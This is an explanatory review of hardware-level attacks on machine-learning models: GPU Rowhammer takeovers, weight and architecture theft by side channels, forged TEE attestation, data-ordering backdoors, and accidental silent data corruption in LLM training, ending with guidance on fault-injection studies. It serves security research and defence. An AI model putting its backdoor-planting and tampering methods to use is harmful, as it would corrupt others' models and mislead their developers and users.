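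Many users have not followed the advice to turn on ECC, or could not. On GDDR cards, ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out cards with ECC off by default.

### Why control of the host matters more than precise flips

Even with GPUThor's flip rates, planting a backdoor by flipping weights would take many flips in the right places. A single flip in a page table can achieve more. A page table records where each program's data are in physical memory, and the hardware relies on it to stop programs from accessing one another's data. GPUs store these tables in their own memory, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them. If a flip gives the attacker's program access to one of its own page tables, the program can change which physical memory its addresses refer to and read or write any data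 on the GPU.

From there, GDDRHammer and GeForge also reached the main memory of the computer that contains the GPU. GDDRHammer took 63 seconds on average. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that both attacks work only when the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, is off, as it is by default. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it exploits bugs in Nvidia's driver, and it gives the attacker administrator rights on the whole computer. The silent error in the GPUThor tests led to the same result with ECC on. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were also suitable, but using them required the IOMMU to be off and left the attacker only 10 milliseconds before the card stopped.

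With this kind of access, the attacker can read the current weights and set any number of them to any value, without rehearsing on local copies as DeepVenom does. They could also alter the optimizer's averages, the training data or a checkpoint. Rowhammer's limits on which bits can flip, and in which direction, then apply only to the first flip, and many different flips would work.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated part of this in GPUBreach. They read a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also changed one instruction in the GPU's loaded copy of a widely used matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Training programs use the same library, but the researchers tested only prediction.

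Taking over the host with GPUBreach leaves the GPU needing a reset, which would interrupt a training run. But an attacker with administrator rights could change the checkpoint the run resumes from. To prevent the takeover, the researchers suggest keeping page tables physically separate from users' data and having the driver check everything it receives from the GPU.

All five attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU. Large training runs usually don't share their machines with other users, so these attacks matter most where an attacker has limited access to a shared machine, such as a university workstation or a cloud GPU that several customers use in turn.

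None of the five attacks appears to have targeted a training run. GPUHammer and GPUBreach damaged models that were making predictions, while GDDRHammer overwrote a test value in another program's memory. GPUThor demonstrated crashes and takeovers.

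## What side-channel leakage adds

A side channel lets an attacker read information but not change the training run. To bias the model, the attacker has to combine the leak with a way to change the run. The leaked information may help the attacker target a bit flip or design a poisoned training example. It may also include a secret, such as a signing key, that lets the attacker alter the run or replace it with another.

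DeepVenom demonstrates that side-channel leakage can guide an attack, as its attacker used the cache to find the weights in memory. Other leaks reveal much more about a model, but the papers that describe them don't show an attacker biasing one.

### Recovering a model's architecture

An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the victim's model needs to know its architecture (its layers, their sizes and how they connect). Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, recovered the architecture from the processor's cache. Their attack requires the attacker and victim to share a physical machine, in separate virtual machines that use the same version of the same machine-learning software. When the victim runs one of the software's functions, that function's code enters the shared cache, and the attacker can then load it measurably faster. By timing these loads,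 the attacker learns which operations ran, in what order and for how long.

The method works only if the two virtual machines share the memory that holds the software. *Cache Telepathy* (2018), an earlier paper on the same problem, also describes a method that doesn't need shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, then checks which of that data the victim has displaced.

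A list of operations does not show how the layers connect, so Hong and colleagues generated every arrangement that matched the list and ruled out the impossible ones. For example, an addition needs two inputs, so two branches of the network must meet there. Larger multiplications take longer, so the timings narrow down the size of each layer. Each layer's output must also fit the next layer's input.

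Hong and colleagues tested this on two systems. For MalConv, which detects malicious programs, 20 arrangements fitted the list, and one was left after elimination. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier designed by an automated search, one was left out of 180,224. Both reconstructions were correct in every detail. The second took 12 hours of processor time, while they estimate that running such a search from scratch takes 40,000 GPU hours.

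The attack was tested on only two systems, and for ProxylessNAS-CPU the attacker knew which building blocks the search had used. Both systems were making predictions, not training. Training might be easier to observe, because it repeats the same operations thousands of times. Hong and colleagues suggest hiding the architecture with useless operations or decoy networks, but they note that an attacker who watches many runs can filter out some of this noise. They also report that the leak persists when the victim uses a GPU, presumably because the CPU still launches each operation.

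A recovered architecture could help a DeepVenom attacker work out which public model the victim is fine-tuning, although many public models share an architecture and differ only in their weights. It could also help with data poisoning. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that poisoned examples work more reliably when the attacker knows the architecture, but they did not poison a model themselves.

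This leak would not help with FooBaR or the feature-map attack, because the list of operations is the same for every image and so does not reveal an image's class.

### Recovering the weights

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used Rowhammer to read a victim's memory instead of changing it. Whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker owns the row with the weak cell, and the victim's weights lie in a row next to it. After hammering, the attacker checks whether the cell flipped, which reveals the value of the victim's neighbouring bit. The flips happen in the attacker's own memory, so the victim's model keeps working normally.

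The researchers attacked a ResNet-18 with 11 million 8-bit weights while it made predictions on a desktop CPU with DDR3 memory. They assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. After 4,000 rounds of hammering, they had recovered the highest bit, which gives the sign, of more than 90 per cent of the weights, and the complete value of 55 to 63 per cent.

They then trained a copy of the model on about 8 per cent of the victim's training data. They fixed the weights they knew completely, kept partly known weights within their possible ranges and let training find the rest. The last column of the table gives the victim's accuracy on adversarial images made with the copy, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

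| What the attacker knows | Days of hammering | Copy's accuracy (%) | Predictions that match the victim's (%) | Victim's accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 0 | 72.7 | 73.6 | 62.6 |
| Architecture and highest bits | 10.4 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 2.2 |
| Architecture and all recovered bits | 17.3 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 1.9 |
| Everything | 0 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The highest bits provided nearly all the benefit. The benefit also varied by task. On CIFAR-100, the leak raised the copy's accuracy from 32.8 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for the victim. On traffic signs, the copy was already 98.7 per cent accurate without the leak.

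DeepSteal would be of little use against a model in training, because the bits it read on the first day would be out of date long before the tenth day. Each round of reading also takes up most of the computer's memory, which an operator might notice.

An attacker might do better to read the weights before training begins. If a company deploys a private model and later fine-tunes it, the attacker could recover the deployed weights and test bit flips on them in advance, as DeepVenom does with a public model. Neither paper tests this combination. The recovered weights would be incomplete, and 8-bit values only approximate the floating-point numbers that DeepVenom's victim models used.

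### How a protected machine proves that it is genuine

A company that trains a model on rented computers has to trust whoever runs them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to reduce that need. The processor encrypts the program's memory and keeps even the machine's administrator out. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers Confidential Computing for its GPUs.

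The customer cannot see the machine, so it has to prove remotely that it is genuine and runs the right program. This is remote attestation, and in simplified form it works as follows:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected environment.
2. It puts the fingerprint in a report and signs the report with a secret key, which the manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
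4. If both are correct, the customer sends the data, or the key that decrypts them.

The proof depends on the signing key staying secret, because anyone who obtains the key can sign a report containing any fingerprint they like.

### How TEE.fail exposed the signing key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained such a key from an Intel server processor by observing its memory traffic with a device they built to sit between a memory module and its slot. The device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

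The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt a value can still recognize it when it reappears. While signing, the processor builds a small table and repeatedly looks up entries selected by a secret number. By matching each encrypted lookup to an encrypted table entry, the researchers learned that number piece by piece. If the table had 16 entries, each match would reveal four bits, and 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number. The signing key can be computed from the secret number and the finished signature, so the researchers needed to observe only one signing operation.

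The attacker needs physical access to the memory slots and administrator control of the operating system. A cloud machine's operator has both, as does anyone who buys a suitable server, but a customer who shares a cloud machine has neither. A key from one genuine machine can sign false reports for any other, so the attacker can extract the key from their own server without touching the victim's. The victim still has to send the job to a machine the attacker controls.

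TEE.fail only reads memory. Intel contrasts WireTap, an earlier attack of the same type, with Battering RAM, which uses a similar device to redirect memory accesses and lets the attacker write to SGX-protected memory as well as read it. An attacker with write access might change a model's weights directly, but that would be tampering rather than a side-channel attack.

### What a forged proof would allow

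Suppose a hospital hires a cloud company to fine-tune a model on patient records inside a TEE. The company runs the job on an ordinary server and sends the hospital a forged report containing the fingerprint of the approved program. The hospital releases the records. The company can then read them, add poisoned examples or edit the finished weights, and return the model with apparent proof that the approved program trained it on protected hardware. It doesn't need a hardware fault to do this, because it controls the machine.

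Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the forgery but not the biased model. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran GPU programs without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, by presenting a proof from a different computer as their own. Those programs were a notebook server and an interface to a language model; they did not attack a training run. But an operator could easily alter an unprotected training run by ordinary means to bias the model.

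A forged report could also support a false claim to outsiders, such as a developer's claim that a particular program trained a model on protected hardware. Even a genuine report would not show that the run was free of faults, because the fingerprint only identifies the software. Checking the calculations requires other methods, such as replaying the run.

### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD both treat the attack as outside what their products promise. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel confirms that it still considers such physical attacks "out of scope". Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

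Calling an attack "out of scope" means the vendor does not promise to protect against it. The label does not indicate how difficult the attack is, and the vendor may still release a fix. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* bulletin covers another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD released mitigations for it in December 2025.

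Side channels that need no added hardware may also fall outside a vendor's threat model. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a machine's operator trace which parts of memory a program inside an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD classes such leaks as known, documented and outside the SEV-SNP threat model. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not how it is accessed, so an operator could presumably learn something about a model's architecture even from a protected run.

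The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears only network intruders, but it offers little to one who uses a TEE because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded by verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only processors known to be in safe locations. Both measures require some trust in the operator, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

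### How the order of clean data changes a model

The random number generator that shuffles the training data starts from a number called the seed, which is another secret that could leak. The seed determines the order of the data, and that order can affect what a model learns.

Take a single weight w and two batches. If the loss on each batch is a bowl, as in the earlier example, the weight after both updates is

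w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁,

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients at the starting point, η is the learning rate, and h₂ is the steepness of the second bowl. Only the last term depends on the order. If batch 2 comes first, it becomes η²h₁g₂.

For example, suppose the gradients are w − 1 for batch 1 and 3(w + 1) for batch 2, with η = 0.1 and a starting weight of w = 0. With batch 1 first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.23. With batch 2 first, it moves to −0.3 and then to −0.17. Random shuffling tends to average out the differences caused by batch order over many steps, but an attacker can make them add up.

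Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested how much damage this can do. Their attacker watches the first epoch, trains a separate small model on the same data and ranks the examples by that model's loss. After the first epoch, the attacker supplies the data in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest. Some versions of the attack only reorder whole batches, while others also move individual examples between batches. The ranges below cover four such orders.

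| Data | Normal accuracy (%) | Whole batches reordered (%) | Individual examples reordered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

Moving individual examples did far more damage than reordering whole batches, because it can fill a batch with examples that all push the weights the same way. The figures in the last column overstate how well the attacked models performed, since they come from the best epoch, which was the first, before the reordering began. Reordering whole batches did no harm on AG News. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by at most about 1.6 percentage points when the program drew new batches every epoch.

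The attack also depends on a fairly high learning rate, which was 0.1 in most of these experiments. The order-dependent term is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so at 0.001 the effect of one pair of batches would be 10,000 times smaller. DeepVenom, by contrast, works best at low learning rates.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with clean images. The attacker computes the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, then looks for ordinary images from the dataset with a similar gradient. Training on these images updates the model's weights almost as if it had been trained on images with the trigger. On a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, a trigger that covered the picture with a faint flag-like pattern had an average success rate of 91 per cent with batches of 32 images, if the attacker could read the model's loss and gradients. With only a substitute model of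 their own, the attacker reached between 49 and 68 per cent, depending on the batch size. Results varied widely between target classes. A second trigger, made of white lines, succeeded 16 to 34 per cent of the time, where chance is about 10 per cent. Ordinary data poisoning succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

The backdoor attack changes the order of the images, repeats some, and leaves others out. The attacker decides which images the model trains on, although every image is genuine and correctly labeled.

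### Knowing the order without controlling it

All of these results assume that the attacker controls the supply of data. Shumailov and colleagues place the malicious code in the operating system, the storage system or the program that draws the batches. An attacker who only learns the order of the data through a leak cannot change it, so the accuracy losses and success rates above do not apply.

Knowing the order of the training data could still guide another attack. Someone with the seed and a list of the training files could calculate when each image will come up, which is the information that FooBaR's attacker lacks, but they would still have to cause the faults. An attacker who contributes some of the training data and learns the seed in advance might also be able to control when the model sees their examples by choosing where to place them in the dataset. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrate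 neither attack, and none of the leaks described here exposed a seed.

They recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. An owner who records the seed can recompute the intended order and compare it with the order in which the data arrived. The owner should choose the seed after the dataset is final and keep it secret until the run has finished, so that contributors cannot arrange their examples around it.

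## Accidental faults in language-model training

Silent data corruption is a wrong result from hardware that raises no error, and it can happen without an attacker. Some chips have small manufacturing defects, others develop faults with age, and a large training run uses so many chips that it will probably include a few bad ones. Companies study these faults because they waste computing time. The companies' findings also matter for security because no published attack has yet caused real faults during language-model training.

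### Faulty machines beside healthy ones

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. Some had passed the tests at first and developed faults only after use in training. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both, with the same data and order of operations. Healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty machine.

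An error in one number carries into everything computed from it. To separate new errors from inherited ones, the researchers repeatedly overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's, at intervals that depended on what they wanted to measure.

| What they compared | When they overwrote the faulty values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of each submodule | After every submodule | 12 of 15 machines made errors, in up to 2.9% of values |
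| Gradients | After every training step | Largest error 5.1% of the correct gradient |
| Whole training period | Never | Loss almost unchanged in pre-training, but the weights drifted |

The submodules are the two main parts of each layer in a language model. Attention combines information from different words, and the feed-forward network then processes each word separately. On half of the 12 affected machines, fewer than one value in 100 million was wrong. The errors came in bursts, and some were very large. In one backward calculation, the wrong values were off by an average of almost ten trillion times the correct value. Some of the correct values may have been close to zero, which would make even a small error large relative to them.

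For the gradients, the researchers calculated

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g is the correct gradient, g′ is the faulty one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In its worst step, the median machine had an error of 0.8 per cent, and the worst machine had 5.1 per cent. However, this ratio covers all the weights together, so it can hide a large error in a few of them. In a model with a billion weights, a 5.1 per cent error concentrated in one weight would be about 1,600 times as large as a typical weight's gradient.

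In the pre-training runs without overwriting, the loss curves looked the same on all the machines, but the weights steadily diverged. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only start the drift. Once two runs differ slightly, ordinary training can carry them further apart, so the distance between the weights is a poor measure of how much corruption occurred.

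The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines were about as accurate as those trained on the healthy one. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, faults typically changed about 5 or 6 per cent of the answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7 per cent.

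But several of the CosmosQA runs had sudden spikes in the loss. Most recovered with further training. On one machine the spike came near the end, and the finished model answered no questions correctly. The same machines had no such spikes on some other tasks. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another experiment on faulty hardware, also found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

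In each experiment, Ma and colleagues ran the whole model on a single faulty machine. A large run averages gradients from many machines, which would dilute small errors from one of them but not an infinite value. Checking for errors also changed how often they occurred. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers checked every submodule, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked less often, probably because the checks left the chips less busy.

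### Injecting faults into matrix multiplications

Faulty machines make errors at unpredictable times, so it is hard to learn from them which errors matter. Altenbernd and colleagues used a working GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, restoring them afterwards. The flips simulated an intermittent defect, at rates much higher than in real systems.

Faults in the forward pass rarely affected the final loss. Faults in the backward pass did more damage because they go directly into the gradient, whose norm ‖g‖ sometimes rose from about 2 to as much as 10^19. Gradient clipping, which multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ is larger than a cap c, limited the effect in most cases. If ‖g‖ is infinite, this factor is zero, so the optimizer ignores the whole batch and updates the weights using only its average of earlier gradients. In a distributed run, one faulty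 GPU could therefore waste a step's work on thousands of others.

The researchers repeated one damaging fault at different rates in 1,000-step training runs of their 60-million-weight model, and the rate made a large difference.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training can therefore recover from an occasional bad step, but not if another fault occurs before it has recovered. The effect also depends on how long a fault lasts. A single one-step fault had no measurable effect on the final loss, while a single nine-step fault raised it by 0.05.

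To repair the damage, Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and recompute the step when they see one. If R(t) is the typical size of the updates at step t, in whichever group of weights is changing most, the program raises an alarm when

|R(t) − R(t−1)| > μ / (α√ΔG).

Here μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's size since the last step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α at 0.05, the value used in the main tests, R must change by 20 times μ to cause an alarm when ΔG is 1, but only by twice μ when ΔG is 100. A gradient that is infinite or NaN always causes an alarm.

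The experiments used LLaMA models of three sizes, trained for 10,000 steps. Faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

| Weights in the model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1 per cent and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But the researchers switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct, whereas a real defect might produce another error.

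Recomputation also assumes that the values at the start of the step are correct. If a bit flip has changed a stored weight, repeating the step uses the same wrong weight and gives the same wrong result. If the gradient does not grow, ΔG is zero and the threshold is infinite, so a small change that does not affect the gradient cannot trigger an alarm.

He, Hutton and colleagues had earlier described, in *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems* (2023), how hardware faults in training accelerators can cause delayed damage through the optimizer's averages. They proposed returning training to an earlier state whenever a gradient went outside a set limit. Altenbernd and colleagues object that such a limit is hard to choose for language models, because normal gradients vary widely and sometimes reach extreme values. Such a limit would also send the run back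 for harmless errors.

### Why faults in queries and keys last longer

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how faults in different parts of a language model affect training over time. They corrupted the outputs of whole components, or the matching gradients in the backward pass, rather than the inputs to matrix multiplications. Each time, they picked many values at random and flipped four random bits in each. They modeled only transient errors in calculations and did not alter stored weights or the optimizer's averages.

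The results, measured as the largest increase in the loss during training and the increase that remained at the end, differed even within the attention submodule. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each word. It compares a word's query with the keys of other words to calculate a weight for each of them, then uses those weights to average their values.

In two small models, faults in the values or the feed-forward network raised the loss sharply, but the increases mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys raised the loss only slightly at first but the most by the end. Attention compares queries with keys and converts the results into shares that add up to 1, so an error in either cannot produce enormous numbers in later layers. Instead, the model pays attention to the wrong words, and training adjusts the weights accordingly.

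"Lasting" has a limited meaning here because the runs covered fewer than 1,000 steps. The standard for normal variation was also strict, since repeated fault-free runs ended with losses within 0.0005 of one another. A fault could change the final loss by more than that and still have little practical effect.

In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less than the size of the gradient. For example, a gradient of 2^−20, or about one millionth, has an exponent field of 107, which is 01101011 in binary. The bit worth 16 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2^15, the field becomes 122, or 01111010. The same bit is now 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536, which is far less harmful.

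TrainSDC applies this scaling to the whole backward pass and reverses it before the weights change. It also computes the queries and keys twice, compares the results, and monitors the size of the numbers passed between some layers. If it detects an error, it repeats the step.

Xia and colleagues tested the protection on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, starting both from random weights. Each fault corrupted 10 values in one test and 100,000 in the other. They also tested the detector of Altenbernd and colleagues.

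| Model | Protection | Extra time (%) | Increase in final loss, 10 values | Increase in final loss, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | None | 0 | 0.0172 | Training failed |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1 | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | TrainSDC | 1.65 | −0.00004 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0 | 0.0230 | Training failed |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Altenbernd and colleagues | 11.2 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 |
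| Qwen3-0.6B | TrainSDC | 6.76 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

The older detector did worse against the smaller faults, presumably because these rarely caused a sudden change in the updates. It also added more than ten times as much time as its developers had measured, so part of the difference in added time may come from how Xia and colleagues implemented it.

TrainSDC worked well even though it missed many faults. In a separate test, its monitor between layers raised no false alarms in 200 clean steps but caught only 35 per cent of the 10-value faults on Llama and 15 per cent on Qwen. It caught 85 per cent of the larger faults on Llama and 67 per cent on Qwen. With gradient scaling alone, 10-value faults raised the loss by only 0.0003 on Llama and 0.0011 on Qwen, so much of the protection came from making errors harmless without detecting them.

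### How often it happens in production

Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Both figures date from before 2025.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent data corruption, or 5.5 per cent of all interruptions. Meta traced all 37 to seven machines, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Like an attack on stored weights, this fault affected very few of them, but the change was far too large for an attacker who wanted to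 stay unnoticed.

The most recent count, from July 2026, covers several training jobs at ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that looks for suspicious calculations during training and confirms errors by comparing repeated calculations. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The rate fell as the company removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second. AEGIS checked only a sample of some calculations and missed at least one faulty GPU, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

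Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without the detector, at least for a while. Even rerunning the same program may not expose a bad GPU, since on one such GPU only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from the same company. Testing before deployment found only a quarter of the faults, and about 40 per cent appeared around a year after deployment. Some GPUs gave wrong answers only for numbers in a certain range. Temperature, clock speed and ECC error counts looked normal.

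The visible symptoms were also misleading. Some faults crashed the program later, in correct code, so engineers looked for a software bug. In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps. This inconsistency eventually led them to a faulty GPU. When the researchers compared every intermediate result, they found that the first wrong numbers had appeared long before the loss changed.

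Nearly all of these faults were in the chips' calculations. Zheng and colleagues say that ECC protected the memory and that their cases did not originate there. Lei and colleagues did find a memory fault, in which a bit flipped in GPU memory between the forward and backward passes and ECC raised no error. GPUThor's three-bit errors are therefore not the only memory errors that can get past ECC, although the accidental flip changed an intermediate value, not a stored weight.

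### From accidents to attacks

These results make some attacks look harder. Training recovered from most brief disturbances, so an attacker who can disturb only the calculations would have to do so repeatedly or near the end of the run. This recovery also weakens planted behaviour, so DeepVenom needed repeated bit flips to preserve its backdoor.

A normal loss curve also doesn't prove that no faults occurred. Most of ByteDance's incidents produced no visible failure, and the weights on Ma and colleagues' faulty machines drifted while the loss stayed the same. That drift was mostly harmless, since the models differed no more than models trained on data in a different order. But the researchers measured this on ordinary questions. None of the studies looked for behaviour that appears only with a trigger, and a successful backdoor would barely change the answers to ordinary questions.

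Accidental faults are also very unlikely to create a backdoor. DeepVenom flipped 19 particular bits in VGG16, whose 138 million weights contain about 4.4 billion bits. A random flip has about one chance in 230 million of hitting any of the 19. Other combinations would presumably work too, but even if there were many, years of accidents could pass without producing one. The absence of known accidental backdoors is therefore almost no evidence about whether someone could plant one deliberately.

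The damage from gradient errors depends on their direction as well as their size. Over 10,000 steps, errors of equal size add up to about 100 times one error if their directions are random, because they partly cancel, and to 10,000 times one error if they all point the same way. The gradient errors that Ma and colleagues measured were small, and nobody chose their direction. An attacker who could choose it might do much more damage with errors of the same size, although no one has shown that this is possible with physical faults in a language model.

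An attacker who can follow a run's progress could also wait until near the end to cause a fault, when little training remains to repair the damage. A single fault at a random time has a one in 100 chance of falling in the last 1 per cent of the run. The CosmosQA model that failed completely happened to have such a late fault.

Accidental faults usually leave evidence in the hardware. Every incident that AEGIS confirmed came from a GPU that later failed again, so the company could find and remove it. A GPU subjected to a deliberate transient fault would still be healthy and would pass later tests. The operator might then suspect an attack, but could also blame a defect that the tests had missed. Lei and colleagues describe one GPU that triggered six warnings in a month without failing an offline test. They consider it highly suspicious but do not mention the possibility of an attacker.

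## How to design and read a simulated fault-injection campaign

Companies learn about accidental faults by examining machines that have failed, but no one has a collection of attacked training runs to examine. Researchers who want to know what an attacker could do therefore have to cause the faults themselves, mostly in software. A fault-injection campaign is a planned series of runs with introduced faults, whose outcomes are compared with those of a fault-free reference run.

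Much of a campaign's result depends on choices the experimenters make before the first run. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes VGG16 on a shared machine and wants to know whether another user could plant a backdoor by flipping bits in the weights.

### The question and the attacker

The laboratory could measure how often a random bit flip damages the run, or it could search for a set of flips that plants a backdoor. The average damage from random flips helps estimate the harm from accidental faults, but it is a poor guide to the risk of attack, because an attacker needs only one set of flips that works.

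A campaign that simulates attacks also needs a description of the attacker. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) describes attackers by what they know about the model, what data they have, which stage of its development they can reach, whether they attack once or repeatedly, and whether they want a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. For hardware faults, the description should also cover which bits the attacker can flip and how they know when to flip them.

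The laboratory might assume an attacker who knows which public model the laboratory started from, has 5 per cent of the training data and cannot read the weights during training. It might also assume that the attacker can flip at most 20 bits, each on a different memory page. The laboratory should define success before running the campaign, for example as an attack success rate of at least 90 per cent with no more than one percentage point of accuracy lost. If it chose these thresholds after seeing the results, it could make the same campaign look like a success or a failure.

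### The fault model

A fault model is the stated assumption about which faults occur, where, when and how often. The table compares the seven settings used in *LLM-PRISM*, the study of permanent GPU defects, with settings that would suit the laboratory's question.

| Setting | Defective GPU (*LLM-PRISM*) | Attack on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | One faulty GPU among healthy ones | The machine that holds the weights |
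| Part of the model | One layer and submodule | Any layer the attacker can predict |
| Values affected | Activations or gradients | Stored weights |
| First faulty step | Any step | Any step the attacker chooses |
| Share of steps with a fault | All for a constant defect, fewer for an intermittent one | A few steps per run |
| Share of values corrupted | Taken from circuit simulations | At most 20 weights in total |
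| Bits that flip | Taken from circuit simulations | Bits the attacker can predict and a weak cell can flip |

*LLM-PRISM* assumes that each run has at most one defect, because simultaneous defects would be rare. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but a campaign that simulates attacks has to allow several faults in the same run. It should also include unintended bit flips, which ruined OneFlip's accuracy on real memory.

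A fault's effect may also depend on when it occurs. Gradients are large and noisy early in training, and the model may be more sensitive to a disturbance later. For accidental faults, researchers can pick the training step at random. An attacker may choose the step, so researchers should also test several stages of the run and look at the worst result as well as the average.

### What each level of injection misses

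Researchers can inject a fault into a simulated circuit, into an instruction on a real processor, or into a tensor, which is an array of numbers in the training program.

| Level | What the researchers change | Speed | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A signal in a simulation of the chip | Very slow | The effect on a whole training run |
| Instruction | The input or result of an instruction | Fast | Faults in parts of the chip that programs cannot access |
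| Tensor | Numbers in the training program | Fast | Whether any hardware fault would make that change |

Circuit simulation is the most detailed method, but it is too slow to simulate a whole training run. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 480,000 hours, or about 55 years, for testing one matrix-multiplication setup. Because circuit simulation is so slow, Altenbernd and colleagues chose the instruction level for their study of language-model training. They also considered tensor-level faults unrealistic because they skip the calculations through which a hardware error would spread.

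Tests with neutron beams show how much the choice can matter. A beam disturbs a chip much as natural radiation does, but hundreds of millions of times faster, and it reaches parts of the chip that software cannot. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put a GPU in such a beam while it ran YOLOv3, an object-detection network. They also injected faults at the instruction level and compared the two methods by the share of silent errors that changed which objects the network found.

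| Number format | Neutron beam (%) | Mixture of four fault types (%) | Single bit flips only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 21 | about 24 | about 7 |
| 32-bit | 27 | about 27 | about 3 |

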